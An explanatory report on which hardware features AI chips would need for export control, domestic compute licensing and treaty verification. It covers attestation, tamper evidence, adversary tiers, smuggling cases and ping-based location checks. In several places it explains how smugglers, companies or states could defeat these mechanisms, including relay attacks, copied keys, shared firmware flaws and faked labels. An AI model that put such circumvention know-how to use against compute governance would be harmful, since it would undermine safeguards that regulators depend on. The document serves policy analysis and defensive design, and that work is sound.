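# Which AI chip features different governance goals need

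## What can an AI chip be made to prove or prevent?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example, and the company's Blackwell and Rubin generations have followed it. Governments restrict where these chips may go, and some impose duties on developers based on how much computation they use. Enforcement so far relies mostly on export licences, company reports and cloud providers' records. Researchers in hardware security and policy have proposed that the chips also help with enforcement, either by supplying evidence about where they are and what they have computed, or by slowing down or stopping when an owner breaks the terms.

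### Why governments look to chips

Training a leading AI model can take more than 100,000 H100 chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can copy data and algorithms across the world at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that an inspector can count and a seller can withhold. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to an estimate in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, as O'Gara and colleagues note, so a rule about them need not affect phones, cars or laptops.

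Chip-based proposals serve three goals. The first is to stop diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user its export terms do not allow; the US restrictions of October 2022 and October 2023 on advanced chip exports to China are an example. The second is to license or monitor large training runs at home, as the EU AI Act does when it places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The third is to let rival states verify agreed limits on each other's compute. The examples of this are still proposals, such as the "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues, which includes chip registries, chip licences and caps on computation. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of twenty hardware mechanisms, covers that proposal.

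### Measuring computation

The EU rule uses the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, as its unit. Regulators measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40 per cent of that peak, a single H100 would need about 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 of them would need about a month.

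Developers therefore join chips into clusters, with links fast enough for all the chips to work on one model. The speed of the links matters as much as the number of chips. Nvidia's current Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's name for its AI chips). Each GPU can exchange 3 terabytes per second with the others in the rack and 0.45 terabytes per second with the network outside.

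Chip generations differ so much in speed that analysts convert capacity into multiples of one H100's, called H100-equivalents, instead of just counting chips. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, or about four H100-equivalents. With 8-bit numbers the rating is 17.5 × 10^15, nearly nine times the H100's speed in that format. A limit written in H100-equivalents therefore has to specify a number format, or the same site will have two different totals. By Nvidia's figures, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 160,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, it would pass the EU threshold in under two days.

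### The security features already on the chip

Nvidia sells its security features as "confidential computing", for customers who rent machines and want to keep their data and models secret from the machines' owner. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the owner cannot read or alter, and the chip encrypts data it sends to the rest of the computer. Nvidia did not design these features for regulators, but most governance proposals would repurpose them.

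Everything an AI chip can prove or prevent depends on its root of trust, a secret key and some checking logic that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a technical post from July 2026, explains that the company fuses a private signing key into the silicon of each Blackwell GPU at manufacture, and that software, firmware and the host computer never have access to it. Outsiders can check a signature made with the key but cannot forge one.

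The next layer is firmware, low-level software that runs on the chip and that the manufacturer can sign and update. When the chip starts, a process called secure boot checks the firmware for Nvidia's signature and loads it only if the signature is valid. Hardware then blocks any change until the next reset, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. An owner therefore cannot simply install home-made firmware, while Nvidia can add functions to chips it sold long ago. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed using firmware updates to put early operating licences on exported chips. An old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, so a verifier also needs to know which version is running.

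Attestation supplies that. It is a cryptographically signed statement from a chip about its identity, its software or what it has done. In Nvidia's current system it works as follows:

1. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a key that traces back to the root of trust.
2. The computer's main processor, which must have its own security features from Intel or AMD, adds measurements of the protected environment in which the customer's program will run.
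3. Nvidia's remote attestation service compares the evidence with a reference list of expected values.
4. If everything matches, the customer releases secrets into the protected environment, such as the key that decrypts a model.

Attestation usually happens once, at startup. It establishes that a genuine GPU with approved firmware and settings was present when the work began, but not how long the work ran or whether it was training. To learn that, a regulator would need trusted software inside the protected environment that monitors the computation and signs a report about it. Nvidia's attestation service does not include such software.

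Confidential computing slows AI chips only slightly when they answer queries. Nvidia measured throughput losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the load, on Blackwell Ultra GPUs running a large language model. The test did not cover training, in which chips exchange far more data with one another.

### How many chips one protected environment can cover

Nvidia's protected computing can now work on more than one GPU at a time. The first H100 release was limited to one, which made it nearly useless for checking a large training run. Papers on chip governance often describe that limit as current, as Ansari did in April 2026.

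In April 2025 Nvidia announced general availability of a mode that places eight H100s or H200s in one protected environment. The mode leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted, so someone with physical access could in principle tap them. Blackwell also supports up to eight GPUs but encrypts the links. The Rubin generation extends the protection to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and the connections among them.

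A rack is still small compared with a frontier cluster. Capacity equal to 100,000 H100s would fill about 350 Vera Rubin racks at 16-bit precision, and a verifier would want to know that all of them, and nothing else, took part in the declared run. At a conference in June, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented the company's method for protecting work across several machines. They listed several difficulties, including binding separate components into one trusted system so that relay and substitution attacks fail. In a relay attack, an operator forwards the verifier's question to a compliant chip somewhere else and passes back its answer. In a substitution attack, the operator replaces the component that passed the check with a different one. A cloud customer has some reason to worry about these attacks, but a treaty inspector would have more, because they would be among the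 most obvious ways to cheat.

Nvidia now also offers attestation outside confidential computing. Its free Fleet Intelligence service, released in May 2026, checks the identity and firmware of a customer's GPUs daily or on demand. The checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on the H100's generation, so a regulator could not extend them to the large stock of older chips without further work. The service also shows operators who sign up where their GPUs are, but it would not track smuggled chips because a smuggler would not enrol. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes the company's assurance that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

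### The features that governance would add

The table lists the features that recur in proposals. The readiness ratings are Ansari's, except in the first row. A "near-term" feature needs engineering but no new research. A feature that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype. A feature is "speculative" if nobody has shown a clear way to build it.

| Feature | What it shows or stops | Readiness |
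|---|---|---|
| Identity | Shows that a signed reply comes from one particular, genuine chip | On sale |
| Location | Shows that a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server, from the delay in its signed reply | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Operation counting | Shows how many FLOP a chip has performed | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation | Shows what software ran, or some property of a training run, without exposing the model or data | Requires R&D |
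| Limits on links between chips | Stops an owner from joining chips into a cluster above a set size | Speculative |
| Operating licences | Slow or stop a chip when a signed, expiring permission runs out | Requires R&D |
| Tamper detection | Shows that someone has interfered with the hardware, or wipes its secrets when they try | Requires R&D |

Ansari's rating for workload attestation may be a little harsh, since it is based partly on the outdated one-GPU limit. The other reason for the rating still holds. Nvidia built its protections for commercial clouds, and a state with the chips in its own buildings is a much stronger attacker.

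The features also depend on one another. A location check is worthless unless each chip can prove its identity, because one chip in a permitted location could otherwise respond on behalf of a thousand others. An operation counter is worthless if the owner can reset it. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, memory traffic and data sent over its links, and Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest path to operation counting. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that Nvidia switches these counters off in full confidential mode, since an eavesdropper could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A version for regulators would have to release a signed total while hiding the detail. More ambitious designs would move the counting to a separate "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything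 else.

Estimates of how long all this would take vary widely. CNAS judged in 2024 that leading firms could close the gaps in 18 months to four years, and that physical protection was the main technical difficulty. Ansari allows another four years for the new chips to spread widely enough to matter. Experts disagree most about verification between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

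Much of that disagreement is about physical attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's protections address, such as a probe on the connection between the GPU and the main processor, but they put sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. A cloud customer can accept that, because a data centre has guards and its owner has a reputation to lose. A regulator may face an owner who can work on the chip in a laboratory for months. Engineers can make the chip tamper-resistant, so that interference is hard, or tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. CNAS regards tamper-evident chips as the easier next step, and possibly a sufficient one where inspectors can visit from time to time. Where they can't visit, nobody will see the traces, so the chip itself has to resist tampering.

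## How do the adversary and the stakes set the security a chip needs?

No AI chip can withstand every attack, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that protection is good enough when cheating would cost most potential violators more than they would gain. A chip that is secure enough for one purpose may therefore be useless for another. The security a goal needs depends on who would want to cheat, whether they hold the chip, and what legal penalties they could face. It also depends on how many chips they would have to subvert, and how much harm would come from missing a violation or accusing an honest owner.

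The security a chip needs also depends on whether the adversary minds being caught. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who cheat openly and accept the consequences. Tamper-evident hardware can deter a covert adversary but won't stop an overt one. CNAS similarly separates minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. It uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation.

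### A smuggler

Tamper-evident hardware is no use against a smuggler or the final buyer, because either can keep the chip where no inspector will ever see it. The exporting country's courts may also be unable to reach them.

The security a chip needs depends on what the exporter wants to use it for. If the exporter wants to detect diversion, the chip mainly has to keep its identity key safe. A smuggler who copied the key could answer location checks from a permitted country, whereas a chip that stopped answering would alert the exporter. If the exporter wants to be able to make the chip stop working, the whole licensing mechanism has to resist an owner with unlimited time.

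Protection against chip smuggling doesn't have to be perfect if bypassing it costs enough to deter buyers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $30,000 for an H100. If bypassing the chip's protection cost $3,000, a buyer would pay a tenth more and the trade would hardly slow down. If it cost $60,000, the buyer would pay three times as much, and many buyers would look for computing power elsewhere. These bypass costs are only illustrations.

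One missed chip does little harm, since a restricted developer needs thousands to train a leading model. A false alarm can be worse if the feature disables hardware, because a lawful customer then loses a working machine. CNAS suggests introducing the mechanisms in stages, with export licences that depend on the chip's destination and security features.

### A domestic AI company

A company that wants to avoid a licence or a reporting duty has much more to lose. The regulator can fine it and inspect its premises, and its own staff can report it. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect it to rely on a few trusted employees and to prefer firmware flaws that it could later call accidental. It might also tamper with a small number of chips that it could plausibly report as lost. Petrie and Aarne compare such evasion to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in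 technical changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed.

Many developers rent their chips and have no physical access to them. They would need the cloud provider's help to tamper with the hardware, and a regulator may be able to rely on the provider as a trusted intermediary. A company with its own data centre is harder to check, but tamper-evident hardware should be enough if inspectors can arrive unannounced and choose which chips to examine.

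Broken hardware would cause many of the false alarms. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have more than fifty interruptions a day. A regulator could not treat every chip that stops reporting as a violation, and a company could hide a few modified chips among the real failures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make it harder to pass off modified chips as broken ones. Otherwise, a domestic regulator can usually resolve doubts by visiting the site or demanding records.

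### A rival state

A state that remains in a treaty is also a covert adversary, since detecting an open violation would not require verification. But it can put hundreds of specialists to work on cheating, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate, and its laws may protect the people who cheat. It may also have helped design or manufacture the chips, which makes their security features harder for its rival to trust. Baker and colleagues find that strong hardware security matters most when the chips come from untrusted suppliers and the prover operates them. A domestic regulator can usually trust the supplier, but a treaty partner may be unable to trust either the supplier or the operator.

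A missed violation could leave the complying state behind in a technology with military uses. A false accusation could wreck the agreement, and Baker and colleagues describe how a state that has complied could face one. The verifier estimates how much computation a set of chips could have performed and asks the state to account for all of it. To leave no room for cheating, the verifier assumes the chips ran very efficiently. If it assumes 50 per cent of peak speed and the chips ran at 40 per cent, a fifth of the estimated computation will appear to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the efficiency developers can achieve in practice, and helping the state to reach it.

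The hardware requirement also depends on whether the treaty uses chips to verify limits or to enforce them. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for verification. Enforcement has to keep working after a state openly breaks its commitments, when the state could assign thousands of experts to unlocking all its chips. For enforcement, the enclosure has to detect interference and permanently disable the chip before anyone can bypass the limits. As with the smuggler's chip, security can't rely on inspectors, but the attacker is much more capable.

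### Ansari's three tiers

Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers by what they are able to do:

- Commercial actors mostly attack software. They might modify weakly protected firmware, disguise a workload or exploit a mistake in the way a chip checks its licence. Signed firmware and secure boot can in principle deal with much of this.
- Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions can also attack the hardware, though only selectively.
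- Nation-states have specialised laboratories that can reverse-engineer or alter individual chips.

For commercial and non-state actors, Ansari wants circumvention to cost more than compliance. For states, he wants an attack to leave evidence that inspectors can find, either on the chip or as an inconsistency in a registry of chips. He models this standard on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

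The tiers are a good guide to an adversary's skill but a poor guide to how secure the chip must be. A smuggler is less capable than a state, but a chip needs more tamper resistance against a smuggler than against a state that admits inspectors. A smuggled chip can also end up with a state-backed buyer, who might have access to a government laboratory.

### Do attacks on single chips scale?

Ansari's case for tamper evidence depends on the claim that physical attacks do not scale. He considers it "economically implausible" for even a highly capable state to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Altering that many would also require people and equipment and take chips out of service, all of which could attract attention.

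The claim is plausible, but Ansari gives no cost per chip. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. The effort needed per chip greatly affects how large an operation a cheat would need. By a rough calculation, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, at 40 per cent of peak speed, takes about 3,200 H100s. Converting that many in a year would take 62 laboratory benches if each converts one chip a week, but only nine, which might fit in a single building, if each converts one a day.

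Newer hardware makes the cheat's job easier, since about 800 Rubin GPUs would provide the same capacity at 16-bit precision. Petrie and Aarne note that large enclosures holding many chips are probably quicker to design and deploy, but that opening one gives an attacker access to everything inside. If each 72-GPU rack had a single enclosure, the cheat would have to open only a dozen. The argument from scale is therefore much stronger when each chip has its own protection, and it weakens with each faster generation of chips unless the threshold also rises.

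Random inspection is also less likely to catch a cheat who needs fewer chips. If inspectors examine a fraction *p* of all chips and a cheat has altered *n* of them, the chance of examining at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Aarne and Petrie use this formula for factory testing, where testing 1 in 1,000 devices gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. At the same rate, inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a cheat with 3,200 altered H100s, but only a 55 per cent chance of catching one with 800 altered Rubins. They would have to examine about 1 chip in 270 to raise the second figure to 95 per cent. These figures hold only if inspectors can recognise an altered chip and the owner has not hidden any.

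Some kinds of cheating need very few chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking rules on large-scale development requires compromising many devices, while illicit fine-tuning could begin with a few and extracting a powerful model might take only one. Tamper evidence offers little protection against extraction, because the model may be stolen long before an inspector finds the tampering.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, calling for enclosures that "could resist even highly-motivated nation states" and wipe their secret keys when someone tampers with them. Such enclosures would reduce the need for inspections, but current ones probably fall short of this standard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five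 years, but warns that they help only when paired with enforcement. For a verification treaty with regular inspections, tamper evidence looks like the better target, at least against attacks on single chips.

### Failures that every chip shares

The argument from scale fails when many chips have the same weakness. A state that finds a flaw in shared firmware may be able to exploit it on its entire stock of chips without opening any enclosures, so inspectors would find every seal intact.

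The security record is worrying. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020, despite the module's high security certification. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Some products have improved. For example, publicly known methods of bypassing an iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. Manufacturers can repair some firmware flaws remotely, but they usually can't repair flaws in the silicon or in startup code permanently built into the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s because of such a flaw would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped roughly that number of data-centre GPUs in 2023.

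Some secret keys would do more damage than others if stolen. A thief who extracts one chip's identity key can impersonate only that chip, and a registry might notice if the same identity appeared in two places. A manufacturer's firmware-signing key is far more valuable, because its holder could make hostile firmware look genuine to every chip that accepts the key. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar danger in designs where tampering destroys a chip's ability to decrypt its own firmware. If one employee leaked that firmware, a sophisticated attacker could use it to unlock all of its own devices.

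Baker and colleagues recommend systems that can revoke a stolen key. But a chip kept offline will not receive the revocation unless it also needs regular contact to keep working. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor block the chip if it has not installed an update within a set period, such as three months. This would limit how long many flaws last, though not those in the update mechanism itself.

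Another approach is to duplicate the protection within each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that firmware-based off-switches could be vulnerable to physical attacks on a single point of failure, and proposes building the switch into the chip instead. In Ansari's account of the design, thousands of small security blocks would each control a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, although he doubts that blocks this small have room for strong defences. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks on every chip. But all the blocks would follow the same design and check licences against keys wired into the silicon, so a design flaw or a stolen licensing key could unlock every chip at once.

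Interference in the supply chain also scales, because someone who inserts a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging could compromise an entire production run. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states. Aarne and Petrie would have an independent party test the devices and distribute them to customers at random, so that a cheat could not arrange to buy a compromised batch. Taking samples apart would help detect devices that differ from the approved design, but not a backdoor in the design itself, because every sample would match it.

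Tamper-evident hardware is therefore enough against a state only if inspectors can reach the chips and the state has no easier way in through a shared flaw, a stolen key or the factory. A treaty that relies on tamper evidence also needs careful review of the design, oversight of production and some evidence from outside the chip.

### Which mechanisms suit which setting

Ansari matches his twenty mechanisms, which include administrative measures and inspections as well as chip features, to four settings. For domestic regulation he favours cloud providers' records, identity checks on their customers, software that recognises training workloads, workload attestation and compute licensing. Voluntary schemes rely on a similar but shorter list, since companies are unlikely to modify hardware or coordinate with competitors unless the law requires it.

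For agreements between two states, he selects chip location, remote attestation, export controls and controls on chipmaking equipment and materials. Remote disablement also scores highly because it gives continuing leverage after a sale, as long as both states share the power to use it. Export control doesn't fit this category well, because the United States imposes it on China without an agreement and the immediate adversary is often a smuggler.

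A multilateral treaty needs the least mature features. Four of the six entries on Ansari's core list require R&D: operation counting, guarantee processors, hardware off-switches and proof of training. In a proof of training, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and a verifier reruns selected stages to check whether the results match. The other two entries, physical inspection and supply-chain controls, are largely available now, and the case for tamper-evident chips depends on them.

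Ansari based these ratings on his own judgement of the literature, without an expert panel, and they are not entirely consistent. He includes workload attestation among the domestic mechanisms that are deployable or near-term, but elsewhere rates it as requiring R&D. The broader finding is more reliable than any single rating because it follows from who the adversary is. Treaty verifiers need trustworthy evidence from chips held by the state they are checking.

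The table applies the same reasoning to each goal, with treaty verification and treaty enforcement in separate rows because they need different hardware.

| Goal | Adversary | Physical access | Scale of cheating | Assurance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop diversion | Smuggler or final buyer, perhaps with state backing | Full, without inspections | One chip can bring a profit; a leading model needs thousands | An identity key that resists extraction; a tamper-resistant chip if it must also stop working |
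| License or monitor domestic training | AI company acting covertly | Full in its own data centre; none if it rents | A few altered chips, or a software flaw used on many | Signed firmware, attestation, tamper-evident hardware and random inspections |
| Verify a treaty | State acting covertly | Full, with agreed inspections | Hundreds or thousands of altered chips, or a flaw shared by all | Tamper-evident hardware, a jointly reviewed design, supervised production and outside evidence |
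| Enforce a treaty after open defection | State acting openly | Full, with no inspections it does not want | The state's entire stock | Tamper-resistant hardware that disables the chip before anyone can bypass the rules |

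## What must a chip reveal to expose smuggling?

Most smuggled AI chips are first sold legally. Nvidia designs the chip, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a server manufacturer builds it into a machine with several other chips. The machine may then pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that each of these sales gives smugglers an opportunity. And because factories abroad make most of the chips, American law enforcement has little chance to intercept them.

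The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export rules using trade and licence data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on users abroad. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS can't reliably determine from these sources where a chip ends up after the first export. A chip that could prove its location would provide some of the missing information.

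### Known routes

Smugglers often work through a company that looks like an ordinary buyer. In a Florida case covered by Fortune (2026), prosecutors alleged that two men created a fake property company in Tampa and used it to ship Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, including 400 A100s (the generation before the H100) between October 2024 and January 2025. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

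*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the Washington research organisation C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three routes into China.

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials.
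- Fifty shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. This is a reason to investigate Megaspeed, but it doesn't show that the company diverted any chips.

Inspections can fail too. DUST Identity (2026), which sells hardware authentication technology and so has an interest in the matter, describes how a group in a $2.5 billion smuggling case fooled Commerce Department inspectors with dummy servers. Surveillance cameras recorded the group using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number labels and stick them back on, then repacking the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. The trick works only when inspectors rely on labels. A dummy could not sign a random number with a real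 chip's private key, so the chip's root of trust is useful even when inspectors examine servers in person.

### Estimates of the total

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move, because the evidence comes from smugglers who get caught. Indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten schemes, which together give a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, have built statistical models to estimate the total. Feldgoise warns that the result depends heavily on how much smuggling stays hidden. If half stays hidden, the true total is twice the known one, and if 90 per cent does, it is ten times the known one.

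Estimates of chip smuggling have grown quickly. CNAS (2023) estimated that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried, and thought enforcement should ideally hold the number to tens or hundreds. Two years later, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* cited reports by six news outlets suggesting that tens or hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip including the server. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined. That many chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

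Public records show very little chip smuggling. At $30,000 each, 450,000 chips would cost $13.5 billion. The purchases and shipments Kondi documented come to about $15 million, roughly a thousandth of that. Kondi counted only chips the records mention explicitly, and says the findings almost certainly understate the problem.

Nvidia used to argue that building big data centres from stolen chips was not technically or economically feasible (Marketplace, 2025). On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips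 into China. In his written testimony, Huang added that "no company alone can stop smuggling", that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Feldgoise considers it impossible to stop smuggling completely. The realistic aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings, and a location check can help even if it misses many individual chips.

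### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification bounds a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing its signed reply. Some sources call it "delay-based". It requires a private key in each chip, which Nvidia's current chips have, and a network of trusted servers in known places, called landmarks. A check has five steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
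2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and uses the chip's public key to check the signature.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the signals could have covered.
5. Other landmarks repeat the check. Each one draws a circle around itself, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The verifier compares that area with the location a registry gives for the chip.

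In step 4, if the round trip takes a time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip is at most *vt*/2 away. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds, or 5 in each direction, puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer because a smuggler could send the signals part of the way by radio or by a laser link between satellites, which are both faster than fibre.

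Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, and the mainland is farther. Even at the speed of light, a 10-millisecond round trip covers only 1,500 km each way, so a chip that replies in that time can't be in either place. It could still be outside Singapore, since much of Malaysia and Indonesia is also within 1,500 km.

Location is harder to verify in Vietnam because Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to show that a chip is not in China. That time includes signing, and each millisecond the chip takes to sign adds 150 km to its calculated maximum distance from the landmark. A chip that took a full millisecond to sign could never pass the Hanoi test. The verifier could subtract a standard signing time, but then a chip that signed faster than the standard would look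 closer than it was.

Real connections are slower than these figures suggest because cables rarely run straight and data waits in queues. The verifier can repeat the check many times and use the fastest reply, which is the least delayed by congestion and still can't have travelled faster than light. With landmarks nearby, the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

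Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing, but GPS receivers rely on signals that others can imitate. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favored timing because it is much harder to fake and still precise enough for export control. It recommended combining timing with a central registry of chips.

### Delays, silence and copied keys

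A chip's owner can make it look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer than it is, because the chip can't sign a random number before receiving it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, whatever network its owner uses. The relay attacks that threaten ordinary attestation don't work here for the same reason. An operator in Singapore could forward the number to a chip in Shenzhen, but the extra journey would delay the reply.

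This protection depends on how the verifier uses the delays. Some internet location methods convert each delay into an estimate of the actual distance, so an owner could shift the estimated position into a permitted country by delaying the replies to some landmarks more than others. If the verifier instead treats each delay only as an upper limit on distance, added delays make the circles larger, and the chip's true position remains inside all of them. The verifier can then confirm that a chip is in a permitted area but can rarely prove that it is in a forbidden one, because a smuggled chip can always reply slowly or not at all.

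| Result of the check | What it shows | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature, fast reply | The key was within the calculated distance at that moment | Someone has copied the key, or will move the chip tomorrow |
| Valid signature, slow reply | The key is in use somewhere | The network is busy or indirect, or the chip is in a forbidden country |
| Valid signatures from two distant places at almost the same time | Someone has copied the key | Either place, or neither, could have the real chip |
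| No reply | The verifier can't reach the chip | The chip is broken, in storage, on an isolated network or in a forbidden country |

One chip failing to respond to a location check is weak evidence of smuggling, because chips fail often and some lawful data centres have no connection to the internet. But if 2,000 chips from one reseller never respond to their first check, or all stop responding in the same week, BIS would have good reason to ask the buyer to produce them. A response from Malaysia last month shows only that the chip was there then, so the checks also have to be frequent enough to leave smugglers little time before anybody notices.

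The check locates the key, so it locates the chip only if the key can't be copied off it. If smugglers copied the keys, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer for a whole shipment of chips working in Shenzhen. A registry would show duplicates only if the smugglers let the real chips answer as well.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), propose solving this problem by identifying each GPU from its hardware instead of a stored key. No two chips are made exactly alike, and the small physical differences between them can affect their behaviour in ways a verifier can measure. A thief could copy a stored key to another machine, but not these differences. In small tests, their proof of concept recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

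Small tests are weak evidence of how the method would perform on millions of chips. Suppose the fingerprints of two different chips match by chance once in a million comparisons. If a verifier compared an unknown fingerprint with a registry of 4 million chips, it would find about four false matches. The error rate matters much less when a chip first reports its identity, because the verifier then makes only one comparison.

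Imitation is a more serious concern. An owner with a laboratory could measure a chip's fingerprint thoroughly before smuggling it, then try to reproduce its answers on a computer in the permitted country. To prevent this, the fingerprint would have to depend on a fresh challenge and be too complicated to simulate in the time allowed for a reply. It would also have to remain stable as the chip aged and its temperature changed. For now, fingerprinting is a promising research direction, so a regulator who wanted to start soon would have to rely on keys.

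Researchers also use the word for a different technique. They have tried to identify the type of GPU behind openly published models, including DeepSeek's, according to an article in Tom's Hardware. Such evidence could suggest that a developer had access to smuggled or rented chips, but it would not help BIS find the chips.

### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is a detailed study of location checks as a tool for export control. It compares five families of methods:

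- physical inspections, in which an inspector visits the site
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

CSET judged the methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

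CSET compared the two methods that passed, pings and inspections, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. In a separate cost analysis, CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

A simplified calculation shows why pings do so well. A ping system has a large fixed cost, *F*, and a small running cost, *c*, for each of *N* chips, so it costs *F*/*N* + *c* per chip. Suppose it catches a fraction *p* of diverted chips, while inspections cost *k* per chip and catch a fraction *q*. Pings find more diverted chips per dollar if

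*p* / (*F*/*N* + *c*) > *q* / *k*.

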